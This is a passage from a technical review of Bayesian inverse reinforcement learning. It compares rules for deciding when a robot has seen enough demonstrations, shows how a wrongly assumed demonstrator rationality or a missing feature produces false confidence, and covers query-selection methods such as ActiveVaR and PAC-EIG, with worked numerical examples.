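Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments, including the grid, a small driving task and a task with continuous states. Under the convergence rule, the agent stops when its learned policy has stayed the same for a set number of further demonstrations, called its patience. Under the validation-set rule, the agent regularly sets aside some demonstrations without learning from them, and stops when its learned policy would choose the same actions as the expert did in those demonstrations.

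The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the Bayesian rule in the discrete tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but it was less accurate at judging whether the demonstrations were sufficient. A policy can stay the same because it is right or because recent demonstrations were uninformative. On the mud grid, several demonstrations from the cell directly above the goal could leave the policy unchanged, and the agent would then stop without learning how bad mud is. The rule also doesn't estimate how large the remaining regret could be. In the 2022 version, Trinh and colleagues recommend it only when demonstrations are extremely expensive and the task does not require near-perfect performance.

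That version also judged the convergence rule more strictly, which made it look especially poor. The rule counted as accurate only if the final policy was optimal in every state, whereas the Bayesian rule counted as accurate whenever its bound was high enough. An agent with a slightly inferior action in one of 25 states would fail the stricter test even if its regret was negligible. The F1 scores in the published paper allow a fairer comparison.

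The Bayesian rule had a higher F1 than the validation-set rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that estimating regret gives better verdicts than checking held-out demonstrations, though a real difference may have been too small for it to detect. The validation-set rule's clearer disadvantage was that it needed more demonstrations, especially in the continuous task.

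Two features of the validation-set rule help explain this. First, a small held-out set is a weak test. Suppose an agent on a 25-state grid learns from eight demonstrations and holds out two. If its policy is wrong in five of the 17 states it has not learned from, it still agrees with both held-out demonstrations about 49% of the time. To be reliable, the rule has to wait for a larger held-out set, and the agent cannot learn from those demonstrations in the meantime. Second, the rule can reject an optimal policy. If going up and going right are equally good and the demonstrator went up, an agent that goes right has no regret but fails the check.

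### Looser limits and better baselines

For normalised regret, a looser threshold lets the agent stop after fewer demonstrations, when its bound is still far above its true regret. In the 2022 version, which covered only the grid and the driving task, the bounds held at least 95% of the time at every threshold. The driving result is slightly more informative than the grid result because it used a fixed reward for staying in the right lane, avoiding collisions and keeping off the verge. The theoretical prediction applies to averages over rewards drawn from the prior and does not guarantee good accuracy for any single reward.

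The published paper reports F1 scores from 0.95 to 1.00 for improvement over a baseline. Up to 9.5% of an agent's declarations could be false at a score of 0.95, as they are for agent A, but at most about 1% could be false at a score of 1.00, allowing for rounding.

A high F1 can also reflect an easy task. If the learned policy meets the required improvement in 95% of the agent's checks, an agent that always outputs "enough" has an F1 of 0.97. Beating a poor baseline by a small margin may be such a task, so the scores mean little unless readers also know how often the policy met the requirement.

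The scores are also hard to reconcile with the 2022 version, in which justified and unnecessary requests had the two highest rates for this measure. If unnecessary requests outnumber correct declarations, F1 cannot exceed two thirds, so the later scores must come from different runs or a different way of counting. Both versions describe the agent as cautious and attribute its low rate of correct declarations partly to how hard it is to achieve an improvement of nearly 100%.

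A flaw in the formula would not lower any of these scores. When the baseline's value is negative, for example, the agent's bound and the experimenter's calculation both have the wrong sign, so they can agree even when the agent approves a policy that is worse than the baseline.

### What counts as few demonstrations

In the discrete tasks, Trinh and colleagues showed the agent one action at a time, in random order and never twice in the same state. The agent had seen demonstrations in roughly 67% of the states before it stopped. On the 5 by 5 grid, that is about 17 demonstrations, which a person pressing arrow keys could give in about a minute. It is still only a third fewer than the 25 needed to show the agent what to do in every state.

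Inferring the reward helped the agent in most of the states that it had not seen. If it had only copied the 17 demonstrated actions and guessed among four directions in the other eight states, it would have chosen correctly in about 19 of 25 states, or 76%, whereas the policies in the 2022 version were optimal in at least 95% of states. But the grid's reward has only four weights, and fixing the length of the weight vector leaves three numbers to learn. Needing 17 actions to learn three numbers suggests that many randomly chosen demonstrations were redundant. Agents that choose their own queries need somewhat fewer demonstrations.

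It is unclear how the 67% would change on a larger map. A grid of 50 by 50 cells with the same four terrains still has only four weights, so the number of demonstrations need not grow in proportion to the number of cells. If it did, the agent would need about 1,675 demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues' grid and driving tasks have 25 and 50 states, too few to show whether the number depends more on the weights or on the cells. Brown and Niekum's 81-cell grids don't show this either, because nine of their demonstrations contain 900 actions, which could have covered much of the grid.

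### When demonstrations are ambiguous

A rule that responds to what the agent has learned should make it ask for more demonstrations when the ones it receives are uninformative. In the grid example that Trinh and colleagues use to introduce their method, the agent has little evidence after two demonstrations about how the small and large penalties compare, so it asks for more. After two more, it has enough evidence to stop.

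The experiment with ambiguous demonstrations covered all four environments, with a limit of 0.5 on normalised regret. In each trial, the agent received either only informative demonstrations or only ambiguous ones, which were still optimal. The more ambiguous the demonstrations were, the more of them the agent requested.

This is good evidence that the rule responds to the content of the demonstrations and not only to their number. But the experiment is small, and 0.5 is the loosest limit that Trinh and colleagues considered reasonable. They also report no results for the convergence rule on the same demonstrations. That comparison would have been more revealing, because a series of uninformative demonstrations could make the convergence rule stop too soon.

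### Tasks that match the agent's assumptions

In the tests with a hidden reward, the true reward was a weighted sum of features the agent already had. The agent also had the correct transition probabilities or could practise in the simulator where the experimenter measured its regret. The main comparisons used optimal demonstrators, although Brown and Niekum also tried noisy ones to see what happens when β is wrong.

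The measured accuracy depends on which rewards the experimenter chooses, even if everything else is right. In the earlier two-route task, where a red penalty of 2 had a 4% prior probability, an experimenter who drew penalties from that prior would record 96% accuracy. But if half of the robot's actual users had a penalty of 2, the robot's declaration would be false for that half. Experimenters could look for such cases by reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of reward, since the four misses in 200 grids may all have involved similar rewards.

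A missing feature is harder to detect, because the demonstrations may fit the agent's model well. If a demonstrator avoids both mud and wet paint, and all the painted cells in the demonstrations are also muddy, the agent can explain every move by mud alone. Its bound may then be close to zero even on a map where the paint is on the pavement. An experimenter could test for this by including a feature in the true reward but hiding it from the agent, then counting the agent's false declarations.

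## Errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator

The bound on regret holds only if the robot has the right model of the demonstrator, which the experimenters ensured in most of the simulations. When a person teaches a real robot, their β is unknown. They may also care about something missing from the list of features or misjudge the environment. More demonstrations may not correct these errors, and can even make the robot more confident in a false conclusion.

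### When the assumed β is too high

In the two-route task, a red cell has a penalty of 2, 4 or 8, and the detour is a mistake only if the penalty is 2. After seeing one detour, a robot that assumes β = 1 still gives a penalty of 2 a probability of 0.074. A robot that assumes β = 5 expects a demonstrator with a penalty of 2 to take the detour only once in about 22,000 choices, so one detour lowers that probability to 0.00003 and the robot stops at once, even at α = 0.99. If the detour was a mistake, the robot's regret is 2, twice the user's limit.

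| Assumed β | Expected rate of mistaken detours if red costs 2 | Probability of a cost of 2 after one detour | Detours needed at α = 0.95 | Detours needed at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.29 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.16 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.074 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.012 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.00003 | 1 | 1 |

If the demonstrators have β = 1 and the three costs are equally common, a robot that assumes β = 5 always stops after one demonstration and adopts the wrong route in 4.6% of cases. That is just within the 5% allowed at α = 0.95, but more than four times the 1% allowed at α = 0.99. Raising α to 0.9999 would not prevent any of these false declarations.

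More demonstrations do not correct the error either. A demonstrator with β = 1 and a red cost of 2 takes the short route about 18 times out of 20. After 18 short routes and two detours, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns over 99.9% probability to a red cost of 2. A robot that assumes β = 5 assigns 99.8% probability to a red cost of 4, because that is the only cost at which it predicts a mixture of routes. Both routes are equally good at a cost of 4, so the robot calculates a regret of zero for either one. If it takes the detour, its true regret is 2. More demonstrations in the same proportions would increase the probability it assigns to the wrong cost.

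### Experiments with noisy demonstrators

Brown and Niekum tested several values of β on their random grids with a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. Because a random action is sometimes optimal, about 15% of the actions were mistakes in states with a single optimal action. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. At β = 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for skilled demonstrators, the bounds were often below the true regret.

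The range up to 10 does not carry over to other tasks, because β multiplies differences in value, so its meaning depends on the scale of the reward. In the two-route task, Brown and Niekum's scaling of the weights would divide every value by 3 if the penalty for red is 2 and by 9 if it is 8. Two people with β = 1 on the original scale, one with each penalty, would then have β = 3 and β = 9, and no single setting would fit both.

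Trinh and colleagues varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations in a small experiment. Identification accuracy, their measure of correct verdicts, stayed above 95% until around 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. The false positive rate rose faster but stayed below 5% until around 20% were suboptimal. On their 25-state grid, where the robot typically saw about 17 single actions, 20% is three or four suboptimal actions.

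The lower figure is the one that matters for safety, and even a 5% rate can add up if it applies to every check. The number of demonstrations the robot requested also showed no clear trend across noise levels, varying by only about 6%. Trinh and colleagues count this in the method's favour. But noisy demonstrations carry less information, so a robot that allowed for the noise would normally need more of them.

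### Random slips and consistent mistakes

The theory of misspecification explains why a robot can tolerate some errors in its model of the demonstrator much better than others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that assumes a softmax demonstrator, has unlimited data and can choose any reward function. They prove that this learner finds a reward function with the right optimal policies if the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often in every state. The guarantee fails if a wrong action is the most frequent one in even a single state.

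Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator meets this condition, since it takes the best action about 85% of the time and each alternative 5%. Their bounds still failed at β = 50, because the robot had limited data and only eight weights on a fixed scale. The fixed scale also explains the error in the two-route task. If red could have any penalty, the robot that assumes β = 5 would estimate it at 3.6, which reproduces the demonstrator's 88% preference for the short route. The robot would then choose the correct route but estimate the loss from a detour at 0.4 instead of 2, so it would approve an existing policy that takes the detour under a limit of 1.

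Skalse and Abate show that if a wrong β is the only error, the learner still ranks all policies correctly, because it learns the true reward multiplied by a constant. A learner that sets β five times too high infers rewards five times too small, which shrinks raw regret in proportion but leaves normalised regret unchanged. However, both Brown and Niekum and Trinh and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, so their robots cannot rescale the reward in this way. Letting the length vary would have the same effect as inferring β from the demonstrations.

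Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the robot treats each repetition of the same oversight as separate evidence. If red costs 2 but the demonstrator has never noticed the short route, five detours at β = 1 reduce the probability the robot assigns to that cost to 0.00003, as low as a single detour does at β = 5. This can happen even when β = 1 describes the person's slips accurately.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) simulates drivers who overlook ice. On ice, the car slips sideways with a probability of 0.4, and the penalty for hitting a parked car is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. An optimal driver avoids both patches of ice on the road. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. A robot that assumes this driver knows about the ice could infer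 that the driver cares little about crashing, when the driver actually wants to avoid it.

Their method estimates how strongly a driver ignores each type of object. In a test with 125 trajectories from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. This is partly because parked cars affect the route so much that drivers attend to them despite the bias. But the method only works if the reward is known, which it isn't for a robot checking for sufficiency.

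Even an optimal demonstrator can mislead the robot through habit. *GRAIL*, a 2026 paper on recognising a person's goal from their movements, simulates demonstrators who always choose the same one of several equally short routes. It reports that methods that treat all optimal routes as equally likely can then confuse one goal with another. In the two-route task, someone for whom red costs 4 might always take the detour out of habit. After five detours, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns 97% probability to red costing 8. This error is harmless on the original map, where the detour is optimal at either cost. On a map where the detour crosses eight white cells instead of six, the robot would declare at α = 0.95 that the detour is good enough, although its true regret is 2.

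### Missing features

A missing feature can produce the same false confidence even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In one example, the penalty for red is 2 and a dog sometimes sleeps beside the short route. The demonstrator takes the short route on ten days without the dog and the detour on ten days with it. The robot has no feature for the dog, so it treats these as ten choices of each route under the same conditions. Assuming β = 1, it assigns a probability of 99.98% to a red penalty of 4. It then rates both routes as equally good every day, so it may walk past the dog or take an unnecessary detour when the dog is elsewhere.

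The obvious remedy is to add features. With a feature for the dog, the robot can explain all 20 choices, and if it has seen only detours on days with the dog, it can recognize that either the dog or the red cell could be the reason. It then needs more demonstrations to separate the two explanations. Designers could even give every state its own weight, which would include the true reward among the possibilities whenever that reward depends only on the state. But if the priors on the weights were independent, a demonstration would reveal little about states that had no bearing on the demonstrated choices, and the robot might never be able to stop asking for more.

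Demonstrators may also ignore features that the robot does have. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, set to 50 or 80 for features that the demonstrator attends to and to 0 for the others. The researchers generate 20 demonstrations for every possible subset of features, repeatedly draw ten of them, and calculate how much each feature varies. The resulting distributions provide a reference for real demonstrations. If a feature varies as much in a person's demonstrations as it does among simulated demonstrators who ignore it, the person may have overlooked it, and its inferred weight is then weak evidence of what they want.

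### Wrong dynamics, discount factors and priors

The theoretical results are much worse for errors about the environment than for errors in β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

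Potential shaping shows how a tiny error can have such a large effect. When the robot and the demonstrator both use a discount factor of γ = 0.90, a shaping term with potential Φ = 1,000 in one state cancels out and changes no decision. If one of them uses 0.91 instead, the term doesn't fully cancel, and each visit to that state changes the value by 10 before discounting. The robot can therefore learn a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly under its own discount factor but is badly wrong under the demonstrator's.

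This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and a reward with a few terrain weights cannot contain arbitrary shaping terms. On the small mud grid, an optimal demonstrator takes the detour when the mud penalty exceeds 1.81 if γ = 0.9, or 1.64 if γ = 0.8. A robot that assumes γ = 0.9 when the demonstrator's γ is 0.8 would misinterpret the detour only if the penalty is between these values, and its regret would be at most 0.29. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

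A wrong prior is different because enough informative demonstrations will outweigh it, as long as the model of the demonstrator is right and the prior gives the true reward some probability. But a stopping rule may stop the learning before that happens. For example, the robot accepts the detour without any demonstration because its prior gives a red cost of 2 a probability of only 0.04. If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no number of demonstrations can raise it. Brown and Niekum's noise experiment did not test the effect of a wrong prior, because the robot's prior was correct.

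### Choosing a lower β

The simplest precaution is to assume a noisier demonstrator, meaning a lower β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. It also proves that when a demonstrator makes a mistake, the probability the robot assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases. The paper recommends erring on the low side when there is no good estimate.

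One of their supporting arguments is that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward always has the highest likelihood, whatever β the robot assumes. This does not hold as stated, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula. In the two-route task, the detour is optimal at costs of 4 and 8, but when β = 1 its likelihood is 0.50 at a cost of 4 and 0.98 at a cost of 8. So if the true cost is 4, the true reward is not the most likely one.

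Their advice is still sensible, because a low β usually just means that the robot needs more demonstrations. At α = 0.95, it needs ten detours with β = 0.1 instead of two. But a low β is not always safe, because it leaves the robot more dependent on its prior. For example, the prior might assign probabilities of 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60 to costs of 2, 4 and 8. If the demonstrator then takes the short route, a robot that assumes β = 1 raises the probability of a cost of 2 to 0.16 and no longer accepts the detour at α = 0.95. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 raises it only to 0.0497 and still accepts the detour.

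### Calibrating the demonstrator

A robot can also estimate β before it starts learning. Ghosal and colleagues gave demonstrators four randomly chosen rewards and asked for feedback five times under each. Because these rewards were known, the robot could find the β that best explained the 20 responses, then use it to infer an unknown reward from five further responses. In simulated grids with very noisy feedback, the estimated β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and about as well as the true value. Ghosal and colleagues report that a fitted β also improved learning from simulated demonstrators with systematic biases and from people in a user study.

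Twenty responses can leave β very uncertain, though. If a demonstrator knows that red costs 2 and mistakenly takes the detour in two of 20 choices, the best estimate of β is 1.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the best estimate is infinite, although about 8% of demonstrators with β = 1 would also make none. A cautious designer would instead use a lower confidence limit, which is 0.91 in this case.

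The robot can instead keep several values of β in its posterior. If it starts out considering 1 and 5 equally likely, then after one detour the probability of a red cost of 2 is 0.038. A robot with α = 0.99 would then continue, whereas it would have stopped had it assumed β = 5. Keeping several values protects against a wrong β only if the true β is equal or close to one of those values.

A β fitted during calibration may also be wrong for the real task, because people may be more careful during a test than during a long teaching session, and the calibration task may be easier. Ghosal and colleagues measured the learned policy's regret, not the accuracy of a bound on that regret. A fitted β could be good enough to find a decent policy for a biased demonstrator and still make the robot too confident in that policy. Trinh and colleagues leave a calibration stage for future work.

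### Learning or replacing the behavioural model

With more calibration data, a robot could learn the whole relationship between behaviour and reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The behaviour can be suboptimal in any way, so the method could in principle cover the driver who ignores ice. But it assumes that later demonstrators behave like those in the training data, and a model trained on skilled operators would therefore have no guarantee for a novice.

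Learning the reward and the behavioural model from the same demonstrations is much harder. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that prefers simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions in this setting. A demonstrator who takes the detour may want to avoid red and be choosing sensibly, or may want to cross it and be choosing badly every time. The designers can't tell which explanation is right from the actions alone, so they have to add an assumption about how people make mistakes.

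*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the probability model with a declared limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator can be. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. For example, one demonstrator takes the detour with a declared loss of at most 2, which rules out none of the three red costs. A second takes the short route with a declared loss of at most 1, which rules out a cost of 8. The short route is optimal at both remaining costs, so the robot can take it with no regret. The method avoids choosing β, but its guarantee fails if a demonstrator performs worse than declared. Generous limits also leave many possible rewards, without probabilities for judging which are far-fetched.

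### Checking the model against new choices

A robot can test its model by predicting choices that it has not yet used for learning, then comparing how often each action occurs with the model's probabilities. The validation-set rule of Trinh and colleagues instead checks whether the robot's policy would take the same actions. If the robot is almost certain that red costs 4, it should expect about 10 short routes in the next 20 choices. The model gives 18 or more a probability of only 0.0002, so observing that many would reveal the error caused by setting β to 5.

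The comparison can miss an error in the model if it uses only totals. In the example with the dog, the model predicts ten choices of each route, which exactly matches the demonstrator's totals. The mismatch appears only when someone separates the days with the dog from the days without it, so they must already suspect that the dog matters. A person who reviews the choices that the model predicts worst may notice such a pattern even if the robot's features don't include it.

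These checks also need more data than the stopping rule. A robot that stops after one or two demonstrations has almost nothing to compare with its predictions, so a designer who wants the check has to require a minimum number of choices. Even then, the checks would miss some errors. The demonstrator who never notices the short route behaves exactly like someone who dislikes red, and the robot could not tell the two apart however many more choices it saw on the same map. It could tell them apart if someone told the demonstrator about the short route and asked again.

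## Choosing the next demonstration or a more cautious policy

When the bound on regret is above the user's limit, the robot can wait for the next demonstration, ask the demonstrator what to do in a particular state, or adopt a policy that loses less under the rewards it still considers plausible.

### Asking where the possible loss is largest

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) introduce ActiveVaR, which uses the regret bound to choose where to request the next demonstration. The robot plans its MAP policy and calculates the α-VaR of its regret from each starting state. It asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest value, updates its posterior and policy, and repeats until the highest value falls below ε. This adds little computation because the robot can reuse the optimal values from the sampler.

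On the mud grid, the robot would never ask about the top right cell, because its regret from there is zero whatever the penalty for mud. The best route from the bottom left cell depends on that penalty, so asking about it can be worthwhile.

Uncertainty about a reward matters only if it could change what the robot should do. Brown and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with four types of terrain. They compare ActiveVaR with active sampling, a 2009 method by Lopes, Melo and Montesano that queries the cell where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain. Both methods make the same first query, but active sampling then queries another cell next to blue terrain, while ActiveVaR queries one next to yellow. Every route from the right-hand side of the grid crosses blue, so another demonstration from there would not improve the policy.

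The robot can ask the demonstrator for help in two ways. In an action query, the demonstrator chooses an action in the selected state. In a critique query, the robot follows its own policy from that state, and the demonstrator marks the good and bad parts of what it did. A critique only requires the demonstrator to recognise good behaviour, which can be easier than choosing an action out of context.

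### Stopping state by state

ActiveVaR checks the regret from each state separately, whereas the formal definition of sufficiency uses the average over starting states. The separate checks can be stricter, because a single rarely used state can make the robot keep requesting demonstrations, but they can also be too lenient. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any of ten states, and in each one it would lose 50 under a different 4% of the posterior. The 0.95-VaR is zero in every state, so ActiveVaR stops. But under 40% of the posterior, the robot loses 50 from one of the ten states, so its average regret is 5. If the limit is 1, the demonstrations are far from sufficient. CVaR would detect the problem, since it is 40 in every state.

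Trinh and colleagues use ActiveVaR's rule to choose the state, but they use their bound on the whole policy to decide when to stop, which avoids this error.

Brown and colleagues suggest dividing a state's regret by its optimal value to make ε easier to set. A result of 5% would mean that the robot's return is within 5% of the best possible. Like improvement over a baseline, this measure fails when values are negative. On the mud grid with a mud penalty of 3, the direct route has a regret of 2.03 and the optimal value is −4.10, which gives about −0.5. The robot would accept the wrong route because this result is below any positive limit.

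### How much the questions save

Choosing questions helps more when random questions are less informative. On 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than active sampling when the robot asked for actions. When the robot asked for critiques, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than starting from random states. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the dense features and rewards, which made almost every trajectory informative. In a grid with a barrier and sparse rewards, random questions required 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

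For critiques, they also compared ActiveVaR with ARC, Cui and Niekum's method of choosing the trajectory expected to be most informative about the reward. ARC learned more from each critique, but each iteration took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. The difference is more than 86,000-fold, well above the three orders of magnitude mentioned in the paper's conclusion. ARC is slow because it considers the ways a person might divide each candidate trajectory into good and bad parts and updates its posterior for each. Few people would wait over 14 minutes between questions, so ActiveVaR is more practical with a person present. If computing time is cheap and the person can answer later, ARC's better questions may be worth the wait.

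The 0.01 seconds probably covers only choosing the question. In the experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resampling the posterior after each answer took from 5 seconds to about 5 minutes, and choosing the next question added almost no time.

Trinh and colleagues compared active queries with random demonstrations in their grid and driving tasks. Active queries reduced the proportion of states that the demonstrator had to show by 12.95% when the robot used normalised regret and by 13.24% when it used improvement over a baseline, without lowering identification accuracy. On the 25-state grid, where the robot needed about 17 random demonstrations, active queries saved only two or three.

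Part of the potential saving may have been lost because the robot chose states by raw regret but used normalised regret to decide when to stop. Normalisation can change how states rank because the denominator differs between sampled rewards, though Trinh and colleagues consider it unnecessary for comparing states.

### Learning to set a table

Brown and colleagues also tested ActiveVaR on a task in which the robot could propose its own test cases. The robot had to learn where a person wanted an object on a cluttered table. In one version, the person wanted a vase in the centre, away from four other objects. In the other, they wanted a spoon in a bowl, with six other objects as distractions. A single demonstration with the vase has several possible explanations, since the person might care about the centre of the table or about the distance from a cup.

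The reward was a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each object and nine at fixed points on the table. To choose a question, the robot generated 50 arrangements by moving one object at a time. For each arrangement, it found the best position under its MAP reward and measured how far that was from the best position under each sampled reward. It then asked about the arrangement with the highest 0.95-VaR of that distance.

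Over 100 trials, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random ones. The 0.95-VaR also exceeded the actual worst-case error on average, and it fell as demonstrations accumulated. The demonstrations came from a program with a known preference, and a physical robot's only role was to carry out the learned preferences.

Measuring loss as a distance makes ε easy to choose, because a user can say how many centimetres of error are acceptable. But distance is not always a good substitute for regret. An error of five centimetres hardly matters for a vase in the middle of a table, but it could put a spoon outside the bowl.

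A robot that chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty can resolve only the uncertainty that its model represents. For example, a robot that has mistaken the demonstrator's avoidance of wet paint for avoidance of mud would not ask about painted pavement. A demonstration from a random state might contradict the model, so designers could reserve a few random questions as a check, even though they are less efficient.

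### Why unpredictable actions can be a trap

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023 that the agent ask for whole trajectories that pass through states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. They measure this unpredictability with entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. But a demonstrator can be unpredictable simply because the choice of action doesn't matter.

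In the two-route task, suppose the map also has a junction where two white paths of equal length lead to the goal. A softmax demonstrator takes each path half the time whatever the penalty for red, so the entropy there is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. At the choice between the red route and the detour, the entropy is 0.54 after one demonstration of the detour. An agent that asks for demonstrations where entropy is highest will therefore keep asking about the equal paths, even though it learns nothing from the answers.

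*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this failure on a 6 by 6 grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions have the same effect there, so the entropy method queried the jail every time and never learned a useful policy. On 8 by 8 grids without a jail, it made little progress after about 50 queries because it kept querying states with several similarly good actions.

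The paper also criticises active sampling, with an example in which the method asks about a state where the agent already knows the best action but not the exact reward. This example is less convincing because it treats two almost equal probabilities as distinct outcomes. At β = 2, the demonstrator chooses the best action 99.97% of the time under one possible reward and 99.999% under the other. In the experiments, active sampling groups probabilities into ten ranges, and both values fall into the same one. With that grouping, the method would ask about the right state in the example.

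### Looking for information about mistakes

The paper's own method, PAC-EIG (probably approximately correct expected information gain), chooses the question whose answer should reveal the most about the agent's mistakes. The aim is a policy whose regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, which is the definition of sufficiency with α = 1 − δ.

For each state, the agent compares the action it plans to take with every alternative. Under each sampled reward, it calculates how much it would lose by taking its own action once and behaving optimally afterwards. It classifies its action as correct relative to the alternative if it loses nothing, approximately correct if it loses less than (1 − γ)ε, and incorrect otherwise. It then simulates the demonstrator's possible answers and chooses the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about these classes.

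After one demonstration of the detour, the robot plans to take the detour too, which is incorrect only if the penalty for red is 2. In that case, the demonstrator would take the detour 12% of the time, compared with 82% on average if the penalty is 4 or 8. Another demonstration at the choice between the red route and the detour therefore has an expected information gain of 0.08 about whether the robot's plan is correct. At the junction with two equal paths, the gain is zero, so PAC-EIG does not get stuck requesting demonstrations there.

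The comparison with each alternative is necessary because an agent can be certain that it is making a mistake without knowing how to correct it. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 0 and that two others are worth 50 and −100, but not which of the two is worth 50. The action worth 0 has the best average value, and its regret is certain to be 50. Seeking information about total regret would therefore teach the agent nothing. Comparing the actions in pairs shows that it needs to find out which alternative is better by 50.

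A related method, Reward-EIG, is designed to gain information about the reward itself. That suits a scientist who wants to understand an animal's preferences, but a robot using it on the mud grid might ask whether the penalty for mud is 3 or 5 even though it would take the detour either way.

### A proof that allows trillions of questions

PAC-EIG has an upper bound on its expected number of questions. The proof has three steps. The numbers below are for a 10 by 10 grid from the experiments, with ε = δ = 0.1, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and five actions, including staying in place.

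1. If no policy meets the criterion, there is a state where the agent's action loses at least (1 − γ)ε = 0.01 with probability at least δ divided by the number of states, or 0.001. This follows because small losses add up to a regret of at most the largest one divided by 1 − γ.
2. The agent plans to take the action most likely to be optimal, which has at least a one in five chance of being right. A softmax demonstrator would choose a significantly better alternative at least e^0.04 times as often as the agent's action, or about 4% more often. The answer must therefore provide some information. The guaranteed minimum is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.
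3. There are 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 comparisons to classify, each with three possible results, so the initial uncertainty is at most 2,000 × log 3, or about 2,197 nats. Dividing this by the minimum gain gives the maximum expected number of questions.

For |S| states and |A| actions, the result is

4 log(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

which is about 9.1 trillion questions for this grid, or 91 billion per cell. Removing the option to stay in place would reduce the total to 1.5 trillion. Even as β approaches infinity, the formula gives about 14 billion, although a perfect demonstrator could show the agent an optimal policy with one action in each of the 100 cells.

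The paper does not claim that the bound is tight. The bound matters in practice because it shows that the agent cannot keep asking useless questions forever, as it can with the entropy method. Like the regret bound, it requires the correct β and set of possible rewards.

### Results on larger grids

In the experiments, the agent needed far fewer questions. Each 10 by 10 grid had a random reward in every cell and only two possible starting cells. The best results came from a version of PAC-EIG that weights each mistake by how often the agent expects to visit the state. By question 50, the agent using this version had zero true regret and met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1. This value of ε was strict because rewards mostly ranged from −10 to 10.

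ActiveVaR and plain PAC-EIG fell behind on these grids by about the same amount. Neither accounts for how likely the agent is to reach a state, so both can use questions on cells that it will never visit. The theorem does not cover the version that did best, although according to the paper most of the argument should carry over.

On 8 by 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG when the demonstrator labelled single states. All three did better than active sampling and action entropy. Visits are spread more evenly in these grids, so weighting by visits helps less. Each comparison covered 16 random grids, which is enough to show a large difference but too few to rank methods with similar results.

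ActiveVaR can also query a state too early in a sequence of choices. Suppose the robot first chooses between rewards of 2 and −2 and then between 10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which reward. With γ = 0.9, its worst possible regret is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, a correct answer there lowers its expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while a correct answer in the second state would have lowered it to 1. This mistake matters little because ActiveVaR queries the second state next.

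### Lowering the bound without a new demonstration

The regret bound applies to any policy, so the robot can also search for a policy with a lower bound. Brown and Niekum tried this on a small map with red and white cells and a goal in the centre. The robot saw one demonstration, which showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. It also had to act from a second starting cell.

The robot's initial policy was optimal for the most likely reward, under which red was only slightly worse than white, so it crossed red cells. The robot then considered changing its action in each state, made the single change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR of its regret, and repeated this until no change reduced it further. Without any new information, the robot arrived at a policy that avoided red and so was better protected against the possibility that red had a very low reward.

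This search can stop before reaching the best policy, because some improvements require changes in two or more states at once. The reported bound can also be too optimistic, because its allowance for sampling error assumes that the robot chose its policy independently of the sampled rewards. Here, the robot chose the policy that looked best on those samples. Drawing a new set of rewards for the final check would correct this.

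### Balancing average and worst-case performance

Finding the policy with the lowest VaR is computationally intractable in general. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR instead. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

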